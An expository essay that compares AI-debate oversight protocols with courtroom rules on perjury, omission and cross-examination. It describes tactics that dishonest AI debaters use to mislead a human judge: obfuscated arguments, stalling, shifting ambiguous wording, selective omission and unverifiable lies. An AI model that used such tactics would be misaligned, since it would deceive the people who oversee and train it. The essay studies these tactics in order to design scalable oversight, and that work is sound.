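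Courts have some similar rules. Under Rule 8 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant who must answer a complaint generally admits any allegation they don't deny, except one about the amount of damages. This rewards volume less than the debating convention does, because a denial takes one sentence and the plaintiff must then prove the allegation. Under the English rule from *Browne v Dunn* (1893), a court may treat a side as accepting a witness's account if its lawyer doesn't challenge that account in cross-examination. American trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste time, and juries can disbelieve something that nobody answered.

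Under the caught-lie rule, one refuted point is enough to lose, which reverses the incentive to tell many lies. Suppose Alice tells five lies and Bob has an independent 20% chance of exposing each. The chance that he exposes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Even if the five lies together would win 90% of the time when unexposed, she wins only about 29% overall. With a single lie that wins 60% of the time when unexposed, she wins 48%, so she does better by telling fewer lies.

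This calculation assumes that Bob has time to challenge all five lies. If he has time for only one, his chance stays at 20%, and the other four lies add no risk. Alice can also surround a single lie with true statements. If she makes 50 claims, one of them false, and Bob can check five but doesn't know where to look, he finds the lie 10% of the time.

A rule that one refuted point loses the debate is also dangerous for honest debaters who say a lot. Suppose an honest debater makes 20 correct statements, and the judge has a 2% chance of believing a false accusation against each one. The debater then has a 33% chance of losing. Honest debaters would learn to say as little as possible, even when the judge needed to hear more.

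Irving and colleagues limit the volume of argument by restricting a debate to a single line of argument. In their vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice may then attack Bali or defend Alaska, but if she says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" she should lose, because she has given up on her first answer. This rule would be absurd for two people trying to learn from each other, but it keeps the debate short, and a debater who already has the best answer doesn't need to switch.

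The structured rules that Barnes and Christiano describe work in a similar way. Both sides list their claims and objections, and the debate continues with only one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Dishonest debaters still stalled by returning to the same question whenever they could choose where the debate went next, so the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for making that choice. These rules don't help an honest debater who doesn't know which claim to dispute.

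### When opponents can refute with evidence

Economists studied a related problem before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi consider speakers who know the same facts but want an uninformed listener to make different decisions. The speakers can present evidence that rules out some possibilities without proving exactly what is true. Lipman and Seppi show that the listener may need surprisingly little of this evidence, and that it can be enough to believe a claim unless someone refutes it.

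The rule works only if, whenever a claim is false, someone who would gain from refuting it has the evidence to do so. This is a much weaker requirement than being able to prove the truth. For example, a landlord who can't prove who broke a window may still have a photograph showing that it was intact when the tenant moved in. Obfuscated arguments fail even this requirement. Bob knows, as Alice does, that the conclusion is false, but he has no evidence to show the judge against any particular step, so Alice wins if the judge believes whatever nobody refutes.

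Time is another constraint. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study it in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a model they call feature debate. In this model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature and take turns revealing up to *N* each. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

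Debaters in this model never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because a debater would have no reason to tell one if the opponent could point it out and the judge could test and penalise it. They therefore assume that exposure deters lying. The model is useful here because a wrong answer can still win when debaters make only true statements.

If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, an honest debater can reveal all of them and the debate reaches the truth. With one more relevant feature, the result can be completely wrong in the worst case.

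Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound. All ten are, but the judge thinks each cable has an even chance of being sound. If each debater can make only five statements, the honest one can show that five cables are sound, while the other makes irrelevant statements. The judge is still unsure about the remaining five cables and thinks the bridge has a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, so the debater who called it unsafe wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one answer takes much more evidence to support than the other.

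On other questions, the judge's opinion remains unstable until the end. If the judge must decide whether an even or odd number of ten switches are on, seeing nine of them may still leave each answer at 50%. If the judge expects almost every switch to be off, each one that turns out to be on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

A debater can also stall by raising true objections. Kovařík and Carey construct questions where one side can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Before anyone mentions either, they cancel out and don't affect the judge's opinion. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the honest one has to use a turn to reveal the solution. In a harsher version, explaining away one problem takes several turns. If it takes three, four objections use up all twelve of the honest debater's turns, and Brandolini's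 ratio would be three to one.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate is failing by swapping who speaks first. If the swap changes the debaters' scores by much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the debate is tracking the truth, because in the bridge example the order makes no difference and the wrong answer still wins.

Debates go better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The pieces then add up, if we measure the judge's belief on a suitable scale, and each debater does best by presenting the strongest ones. If they present those first, the judge can stop as soon as the trailing side can no longer catch up, without hearing a long list of weak points. For example, if that side's latest argument moved the judge by two units and it has three turns left, it can gain at most six units, so the judge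 can stop if it trails by more than that.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy for obfuscation is to make Alice write down all 100 steps. Bob can then examine each one, predict how a human would judge it, and point to the bad one. The judge checks only that step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turns this idea into a set of protocols. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a reasonable amount of work. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, rather than exponentially. In the simplest case, for a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, only modestly more than doing the computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however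 long the computation is.

Each of these protocols gives the honest debater a strategy that wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The simplest results assume that the same question always gets the same human judgement. Further theorems allow for judgements that vary randomly, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors checked the main one with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

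Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody has to check every passage, but experts can't read every draft in full during training. Under the protocol, the experts would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

This defeats the RSA-2048 tactic, because the dishonest debater would have to rule out far too many candidates to write a complete argument that the number has no factors below *X*. But an honest debater must also write a complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a key limitation, since the models must be able to produce reasoning, possibly very long, that careful humans could have judged in full. A model that recognises a faulty bridge design from experience would have to turn that recognition into a complete engineering argument. In the code review example, the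 coder would have to document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

The protocol also changes how people would use the trained system. In the 2018 proposal, users could take the first answer without a debate. Under the new protocol, the opponent keeps checking answers after training, without human judges, and users trust an answer only if the opponent doesn't point out a flaw.

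*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or binary digits, that a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. Suppose a computation consists of simple logical operations, or gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number and Alice's values for its two inputs and output, then checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

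The judge reads 23 bits, 20 to name one gate out of a million and three for the values. With *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The twenty choices of "upper" or "lower" in the prime game similarly combine to name one number out of a million.

The main theorem extends this to essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently. For an input of *n* bits, the judge has to read a number of bits proportional to log *n*. No protocol can do much better, because a judge who reads fewer than about log₂(*n*) bits can't take account of every part of the input that might matter. Letting the judge choose at random what to read makes little difference.

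Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is slightly low as a general figure, because their own formula gives 43 if the number of gates the computation needs is the square of the input size. But 43 queries is still very few, so the judge's workload clearly isn't the obstacle in theory.

But the theorem again gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Alice may write a million values while the judge reads only 23 bits, and Bob must know which value is wrong. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries. It shows that checking a refutation can take very little work, but not how much work it takes to find one.

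### Making doubt count

*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes prover-estimator debate, in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The protocol keeps the efficiency of splitting an argument without requiring Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
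4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction. The protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with his later estimates for its parts, except in the last round, when it compares his estimate with a human judgement. Later rounds count for more, so that if Bob is dishonest, Alice gains more when he is finally caught than she lost earlier.

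Suppose the 100-step argument is now arranged in ten groups of ten, and Bob knows that one group contains a flaw but not which one. He says that each group is 90% likely to be sound and that exactly one is unsound, which is consistent with his view that the whole argument fails. Alice picks a group, and Bob spreads his 10% doubt about it evenly over its ten steps, rating each step 99% likely to be right.

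She could say that Bob's 99% is too low for some step. 99 times in 100, the step is right and she gains 0.01, the size of Bob's error. The other time, she has picked the false step and loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero unless she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob doesn't.

The earlier rules in effect gave Alice the benefit of the doubt, since Bob lost unless he found a false step. Now Alice has to show that his doubts are misplaced. Bob can win without proving that a particular statement is false, so obfuscation is no longer rewarded, even if no lie is exposed in the sense used so far.

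Some honest arguments are hard to defend against small doubts. If Alice honestly presents 100 true steps that all have to hold, a dishonest Bob can express slight doubt about each and reject the conclusion. He is barely wrong about any single step, so she gains very little by challenging him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

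If one randomly chosen step in a ten-step chain is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 10. A second example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If a randomly chosen quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. Similarly, a prosecution that depends on every link in a chain of inferences is less stable than one with several independent witnesses.

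Under these conditions, the paper proves that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns at least a certain positive amount, whatever the estimator does. It also proves that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average earnings to roughly that amount multiplied by how often the prover answers correctly. A prover who is right half the time can therefore be limited to about half that amount. This second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

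Prover-estimator debate can also speed up training. If each claim splits into ten parts over four levels, an opponent who picks parts at random reaches a single flaw once in 10,000 debates. If the honest argument is stable with ρ equal to 4, the protocol gives a useful signal after a number of debates proportional to 4⁴, or 256. This advantage disappears for a long chain of steps, where ρ is as large as the number of parts. The paper suggests handling mathematical claims separately, by requiring proofs that a computer can check.

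The estimator may take a lot of compute. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her claims into very few parts. The proof gives only an upper limit, though, and a real model might need much less.

The 2026 paper revises a version first released in 2025, which had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof.

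A harder problem is that the result shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. In practice, Bob would have to learn suitable probabilities from the results of debates. The paper recommends training him more often than Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current tactics, but it reports no experiments on whether language models learn which claims to doubt.

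## Lies that the opponent cannot see

More computing power would help Bob find the false step in a long argument, but it wouldn't help him find out what somebody saw on an empty street. Even a capable opponent can be helpless against a simple lie if only the liar knows the fact, or if both sides know it but the judge can't check it.

### Facts that only the speaker knows

A Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in 1998 after a man from the neighbourhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. No physical evidence connected Townsend to the break-in, and the people inside couldn't identify him. Townsend later ran into the man in prison, where the man said that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) reprints this account. Townsend left prison in 2007 and received a full pardon in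 2025.

Townsend knew all along the identification was wrong but had no way to show it. He couldn't tell whether the witness was lying or mistaken. His lawyer could have asked what the witness was doing outside that night, but the witness could have given any answer that fitted the known facts.

Sometimes the victim of a lie knows it is a lie but cannot expose it. Chicago police sergeant Ronald Watts and his officers planted drugs and weapons on people, and according to The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026), courts wrongly convicted more than 200 of them of possession. A laboratory could confirm that the drugs were real, which helped the officers. The only other evidence was a police officer's word against that of someone accused of a drug crime.

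Lies about memory and intention are harder still to expose. If a witness says "I don't remember", a video can show what happened but not whether the witness remembers it. Cooter and Emons quote the legal scholar Zimring, who says judges and juries discount this "convenient amnesia" but few of these witnesses face perjury charges. If a builder takes a deposit and never starts work, the lack of a building doesn't show whether the builder planned to steal the money or meant to do the job and ran out of funds.

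Irving and colleagues recognised a limit of this kind in AI debate. Some questions involve more material than a judge can examine, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky that may support a theory about the early universe. They propose that the debaters reveal small parts of the material, which works only if the debaters cannot lie about what those parts contain. They write that it is impossible to usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

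Suppose both debaters see a coin land tails, and the judge knows only that this coin lands heads 80% of the time. Bob truthfully says tails and Alice says heads. Neither has any evidence to show the judge, who goes by the odds and picks Alice. The exposure rate is zero, so a lie wins whenever it is more plausible than the truth. If the debaters choose their own answers, training would teach both of them to say heads every time. They would be right 80% of the time, but only by repeating what the judge already believed. With a fair coin, neither answer has an advantage, so training doesn't reward telling the truth.

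### Attempts to count undetected lies

Psychologists who studied perjury reported in 2020 that it occurred in 29.9% of interactions with legal personnel. That figure relies on self-reports, and liars have reasons to underreport. It also seems to cover much more than testimony, including conversations with police officers, which rarely take place under oath. An unsworn lie usually isn't perjury.

The same researchers also used a laboratory task in which participants scored their own work, shredded the paper and reported the result. The researchers counted the behavior of 54% of participants as similar to perjury, and paying people made no difference. A similar share lied in Laske's die-rolling game when there were no audits. Many people will apparently lie for very little when they think nobody can check. But the shredding task had no opponent trying to catch lies and no threat of prison,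 so it is a poor guide to how often witnesses lie.

A much higher figure comes from paternity suits in Chicago, where some judges used lie-detector tests to help them decide. Arther and Reid (1954), in *Utilizing the Lie Detector Technique to Determine the Truth*, studied 312 of these cases over six years and concluded that 93% of the people tested had "lied in some respect" in court about their sexual relationship. *Tree v. Ralston* (Potoker, 1970), a New York family court ruling, gives the figure as the 93% of 589 parties and witnesses who had admitted perjury to the examiners.

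This figure is of very little use for judging testimony in general. In a disputed paternity case, the parties often contradict each other about whether they had sex, so at least one is almost certainly lying. The 93% also combines serious lies with minor ones. Some men denied any intercourse with the mother during the period of conception, while some mothers exaggerated how often it had happened. Reid's own firm ran the tests and had an interest in showing that they worked. The admissions came from people who had just taken a lie detector test, and outsiders could not check whether the admissions were true.

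Exonerations provide firmer evidence because somebody eventually established that the conviction was wrong. The *2024 Annual Report* of the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, attributes 106 of that year's exonerations, or 72%, at least partly to perjury or false accusation (falsely accusing someone of a crime, whether or not under oath). For 2025, the Registry had found 97 exonerations by April 2026. Levy quotes its breakdown, in which officials committed perjury in 30 cases and knowingly permitted perjured testimony in 10.

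The Registry includes a lie only if it helped to convict an innocent person and someone later uncovered it. It leaves out lies in civil suits, lies that helped guilty defendants go free, and lies that the jury didn't believe, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how often witnesses lie in trials generally.

The counts also depend heavily on where people look. The Charles Smith Blog reports that 99 of the 105 drug exonerations in 2022 came from the cases connected to Watts in Cook County, Illinois. In Houston, a review unit found that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory results showed that they had no illegal drugs. Because they pleaded guilty, there was no trial and nobody cross-examined a witness.

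Even when a lie comes out, it often takes years. Only about a third of the exonerations from 1989 to 2012 involved DNA, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Registry finds more exonerations in 2012* (2013). Most followed the late disclosure of perjury or mistaken identification. Legal Reader's *Exoneration Takes Years in Some States and Months in Others* describes a law firm's analysis of more than 3,700 exonerations through July 2026. The median wait was a year or less in several states and 14.7 years in Louisiana. Such a delay would make exposure useless for training AI debaters, because the model would already have been rewarded for the lie.

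Estimates of police perjury have similar problems. New York officers lied in court so often that they called it "testilying". Cooter and Emons describe one version, in which an officer on duty on the day of the trial claimed to have seen what a colleague who was off duty that day had seen. Everything in such testimony could be true except who had witnessed it, so the defence had little to contradict. The Mollen Commission, which investigated police corruption in the city, also described the practice in its 1994 report, but such an investigation can establish only that officers lie, not how often.

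*Testilying* (1996), by the law professor Christopher Slobogin, cites a survey in which judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers estimated that police commit perjury in 20% to 50% of hearings about whether a search was legal. The respondents know the courts well, but they were guessing about lies that mostly went unexposed.

A more indirect method is to look for suspicious changes in what officers say. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence. Researchers who compared New York drug arrests before and after the ruling found that officers had begun to testify far more often that the suspect dropped the drugs in plain view, which made a search unnecessary. Suspects probably hadn't started dropping drugs that much more often, so the comparison is good evidence that some officers lied. But it doesn't show which statements were false,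 and would have been little help to any one defendant.

Records of exposed lies can't give the true rate of false testimony, because they leave out the lies that succeed. Fifty exposed lies could mean that witnesses told 100 and the courts caught half of them, or that they told 5,000 and the courts caught 1%. To tell which, researchers would need to learn the truth in a sample of cases chosen without regard to whether anyone suspected a lie. DNA tests on a random set of old convictions would come close, but they would show only which convictions were wrong, not whether a witness had lied or made a mistake.

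### Watching the witness

When nobody can check a fact, the judge can still watch the person who asserts it. In *Tree v. Ralston*, the mother said her sexual relationship with the respondent lasted until October 1968. He said it ended that April and that he didn't see her after May, but he admitted on cross-examination that she had slept at his home in June. Judge Potoker believed her, and noted that the court had ample opportunity to observe the witnesses' demeanour.

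The admission damaged the man's credibility, but it didn't settle who the father was. The baby was born at full term in late June 1969, so it was probably conceived around the start of October 1968, more than three months after the night he admitted to.

Demeanour is weak evidence of lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and other professionals also tend to do only slightly better than chance.

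Suppose one witness in four lies, and a judge performs at these rates. Out of 400 witnesses, the judge identifies 47 of the 100 liars but also disbelieves 117 of the 300 who are honest. Only 29% of the people the judge calls liars have lied, compared with 25% of all the witnesses. A judge who punished people on this basis would mostly punish honest witnesses.

Most of these experiments used lies with low stakes. A defendant on the witness stand in a murder trial may be more nervous than a student in a laboratory, whether guilty or innocent. Bond and DePaulo found that people who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, which puts honest witnesses with a lot to lose at a disadvantage.

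People detect lies better when they have facts to compare a statement with. In experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), participants who knew relevant facts judged 75% of statements correctly, against 57% for those who didn't. People also seem to rely on outside information to catch lies in everyday life. When Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a recent lie, most mentioned information from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time.

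### Records and the duty to hand them over

A document or recording can let a judge check a fact that was previously private. Cooter and Emons give the example of a pedestrian who testifies that a traffic light was red. Someone then finds a photograph showing that it was green. Paternity has also become easier to check. In 1970, New York courts accepted blood tests only to rule a man out as the father, and Potoker had to decide mostly by whom he believed. A DNA test would now answer the question almost conclusively.

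Evidence is especially useful if the liar doesn't know about it. Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had Swedish police trainees interview people about a mock theft. Some trainees had learned to hold back their evidence until the suspect had given an account. They judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. A guilty suspect who doesn't know that the police found his fingerprints on a briefcase may deny touching it. If he knows, he can say he moved it to look for something.

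Recordings can also settle what happened in a closed room. Levy reprints the case of six Chicago men convicted over a killing in 1987. Detective Reynaldo Guevara and his partner used violence to obtain false confessions in such cases. DNA from the murder weapons later excluded all six men. A full recording of the interrogations would have let a court hear what the detectives did, instead of weighing their word against the suspects'. A recording that began after the violence would have made the confessions look more convincing.

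The useful records often belong to the side that wants to hide them. American civil courts address this through discovery, a stage before trial in which each party can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. The rules require a party to volunteer only the documents it may use to support its own case, so the opponent has to ask for the rest. In England, standard disclosure also covers documents that harm the side holding them. In both countries, the party with a reason to conceal a document is usually the one that searches for it, and an opponent who has never seen the document may not notice that it is missing.

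The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must give the defence evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. Defendants have no matching duty to hand over evidence of their own guilt. The *Brady* rule can give the defence records it could not have found itself, but only if prosecutors recognise them and hand them over.

By the Registry's count, 55 of the 97 exonerations in 2025 involved a failure to disclose favourable evidence. Criminal Legal News' *Nearly 150 exonerations 2024 highlight persistent flaws US criminal justice system* describes the case of Sandra Hemme, whom Missouri exonerated after 43 years. Prosecutors had not disclosed evidence that could have undermined her false confession. Quinlan (2026), in *Texas Court Tosses Rape Convictions Over Withheld Evidence*, reports that a majority of the state's highest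 criminal court recently vacated the convictions of three men because prosecutors had allowed their main witness, the accuser, to testify falsely.

These cases show that a disclosure duty can fail, just as a lie can succeed, because the opponent doesn't know what to look for. Like other exonerations, they don't measure how often prosecutors hide evidence.

### True statements that leave things out

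A speaker can also mislead by omission. Suppose a company has run ten tests of a drug, and only four found any benefit. If its expert accurately describes only those four, the listener will probably overestimate the drug's benefit.

Witnesses swear to tell the whole truth, but they mostly answer the questions that lawyers ask. In the United States, a literally true but misleading answer isn't perjury. Courts rely mainly on the other side to supply what is missing. If a lawyer reads out part of a letter, for example, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the opponent introduce any other part that in fairness the court should consider at the same time.

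A lawyer in an ordinary trial generally needn't volunteer facts that hurt the client. But if a judge hears only one side, as may happen with an emergency order, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to reveal all known material facts, including harmful ones. AI debate has no equivalent rule for when a user takes a trained debater's first answer and no opponent is there to mention the six failed tests.

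A suspicious judge can sometimes remove the advantage of leaving evidence out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove how good their product is but may stay silent. If buyers know that the seller has the proof, they should read silence as a bad sign. The sellers with the best products therefore disclose. Buyers then expect less of everyone who is still silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on until only the sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing. By this reasoning, a judge who knows that the drug company ran ten tests should assume that the six missing ones went badly.

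This reasoning fails if the judge doesn't know that the evidence exists. A judge who has never heard of the other six tests cannot hold their absence against the company. The reasoning also fails if the speaker might have nothing more to show, because silence could be innocent.

A debate can also reach the right answer when a debater argues selectively. Holland and colleagues point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true claims a debater presents, how it frames them or the order it presents them in.

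### What an equally informed AI opponent can see

An AI opponent can close some of these gaps much better than a human lawyer can. If Alice describes the four successful tests and Bob has read all ten reports, he can bring up the other six, and he has good reason to because it may win him the debate. The designers can also improve considerably on discovery by giving both debaters the same files, so that neither has to trust the other to hand anything over.

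The drawback is that Alice now knows everything Bob can prove. She won't make the mistake of Hartwig's guilty suspects, who contradicted evidence they didn't know about. If she lies, she can choose a lie that none of the files contradicts.

In self-play, Bob has learned the same general facts as Alice, but he doesn't automatically know what she did on a particular occasion. Suppose Alice repairs a program and says that she ran all the safety tests before finishing. Bob can check this if he has a complete log of her work that she didn't write herself. Without such a log, he is in much the same position as a lawyer who has to ask the witness what happened.

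Lies about Alice's beliefs and intentions are harder to catch. Suppose she says she doesn't know the answer to a question, and Irving and colleagues' rule would reward her for saying so. Bob may be able to prove the right answer, but that doesn't prove Alice knew it. Because he is a copy of her, he may have a good idea of what she knows, and access to her internal activations could make him even more confident.

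The judge would then have to trust Bob's reading of those activations. The lie detector in *Tree v. Ralston* posed a similar problem. The man's lawyer asked for a polygraph test because the case depended almost entirely on the parties' own word. Potoker did not rely on one, because the New York courts had not recognised the polygraph as a valid scientific device. A tool for reading activations could gain that recognition if researchers tested it on statements whose truth and sincerity they already knew. Until then, the judge can't check a claim such as "her activations show that she is lying".

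Giving Bob more information doesn't help with the hidden coin, because he already knows how it landed. AI developers could instead give the judge access to the fact or leave the question out of training. They have more freedom here than Potoker, who had to decide who the father was despite poor evidence. But they would have to recognise in advance which questions depend on something the judge can't check, and a debate about a program or a medical treatment may reach such a point only after several rounds.

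Bob also has little reason to point out an omission if doing so won't help him win. If he and Alice give the same answer, both may leave out the same inconvenient fact. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, the judge can treat whatever both debaters agree on as true. Because only one of them can win, either might gain by revealing the fact, but only if the judge would believe it.

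## Cross-examination: pinning a lie down so that it can be shown

Bob may have the evidence to prove that Alice's statement is false, yet fail to expose her because she says she meant something else. Before he can refute her, he has to make her settle on a meaning.

### How the dishonest debaters escaped

In the early physics debates at OpenAI, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters, and nothing forced the dishonest debater to answer a question. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about a melting iceberg in which the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question. The researchers knew this was stalling, but it looks like a reasonable request for clarification to a judge who doesn't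 know the physics. Judges also struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

The dishonest debater could also gain control of the framework, meaning the way the debate breaks the problem into parts. In a bad framework, every claim can be true and the conclusion still false. For example, a shopkeeper might argue that her shop makes money because each product sells for more than it cost her. If her figures are all right, an opponent who checks them one by one will find nothing to refute, even though she has left out the rent.

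The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack the other side's framework. The researchers therefore changed the rules so that both debaters presented their cases at the same time before raising objections. Each debater also had to concede or contest each objection, which made questions harder to ignore. But the rules now limited each argument to 250 characters, which left little room for definitions, and the dishonest debater began to exploit vague wording.

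### One phrase with two readings

In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air bubble escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would such an increase make the water spill over? |
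|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The argument works only if one meaning of "the iceberg" gives a yes in both columns, and neither does. But the debater can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent disputes the increase, or the ice and the air together if the opponent disputes the spill.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even for a fairly simple idea like displacement. They expected it to be much harder with less familiar concepts. The judge can't simply penalise vague wording either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be vague.

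### Questions to separate copies

Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at any point in a debate and question it later, which nobody can do with a person. This forces the debater to keep its story consistent. Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the technique had made debate seem much more promising to her.

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, Bob picks a passage Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in up to 200 characters. A copy of Alice, saved just after she wrote that passage, answers without knowing what happened next. Bob can ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and show the judge whichever answer he likes. The judge doesn't have to read the others.

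Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. She says five of her nine are no greater than 10, and Bob objects that there are only four. She then splits the five into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

If "between" includes 5, her last count is correct, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she hasn't counted anything twice, but her last count is wrong, because the range contains only one prime. Bob can object to the count or to the addition, but Alice can then choose the meaning that defeats his objection.

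Before objecting, Bob asks a saved copy to define "between 5 and 10" with greater-than and less-than signs. In the researchers' example, the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob then disputes the count, and the judge has only five numbers to check. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have disputed the addition instead.

The copy can't choose the convenient meaning, because it doesn't know which objection Bob will make. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random with equal odds, the chance that ten copies all gave the same definition would be 1 in 512, so Bob would almost certainly have two contradictory answers to show the judge. If each copy gives the same definition 99% of the time, all ten will probably agree, but then Alice has in effect committed herself to that definition, and Bob can attack any claim that is false under it.

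### What separation adds in theory

Questioning separate copies of a debater allows a debate, in theory, to settle a larger class of problems. Barnes and colleagues describe this as a step from PSPACE to NEXP. A computer can solve any PSPACE problem with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. NEXP also includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for a judge to read. Computer scientists believe NEXP is the larger class, but nobody has proved it.

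Alice says that she can colour a map of 2¹⁰⁰ regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short rule determines which regions are neighbours, but there are too many regions for anyone to read out the whole colouring. If the judge asks Alice about one region and then about its neighbour, she can name two different colours even if no such colouring exists.

Now suppose that separate copies of Alice each answer one question. If her claim is false and the copies all follow one fixed colouring, at least two neighbouring regions must have the same colour, and Bob can tell the judge which two to ask about. If the copies make up colours as they go, two copies will sometimes give different colours for the same region. Either way, the judge can catch the lie by comparing a few short answers. In 1990, the computer scientists László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved a closely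 related result, that a judge can settle any NEXP problem by questioning two untrustworthy witnesses who can't communicate.

Bob still has to find the matching pair among 2¹⁰⁰ regions. The theory assumes that he can, so questioning copies doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" differently, to mean checking a single step of the opponent's computation. That requires no separate copies and doesn't take debate beyond PSPACE.

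### Weaknesses of questioning copies

Barnes and colleagues wrote that the method seemed to help in practice, but they gave no counts. They also suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. For instance, a copy could reply that a question is badly framed. Bob could show the judge this reply and argue that Alice can't rely on a claim she won't confirm, but the judge would have to recognise the evasion.

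Training may also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies give the same answers and the opponent can't predict them, but the opponent is a copy too. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Anything that helps teammates coordinate also helps the other team predict them. They thought this game had no equilibrium.

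One reader who commented on the write-up doubted that Bob would know what Alice's copies would say, because two identical debaters may spend their effort on different sides of the question. The reply was that the debaters could share internal activations as well as weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Another reader worried about questions so obscure that an honest debater and its copy would answer them differently. Letting the questioner choose which answer to quote makes this worse. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 2% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one, which it can quote to support a false accusation.

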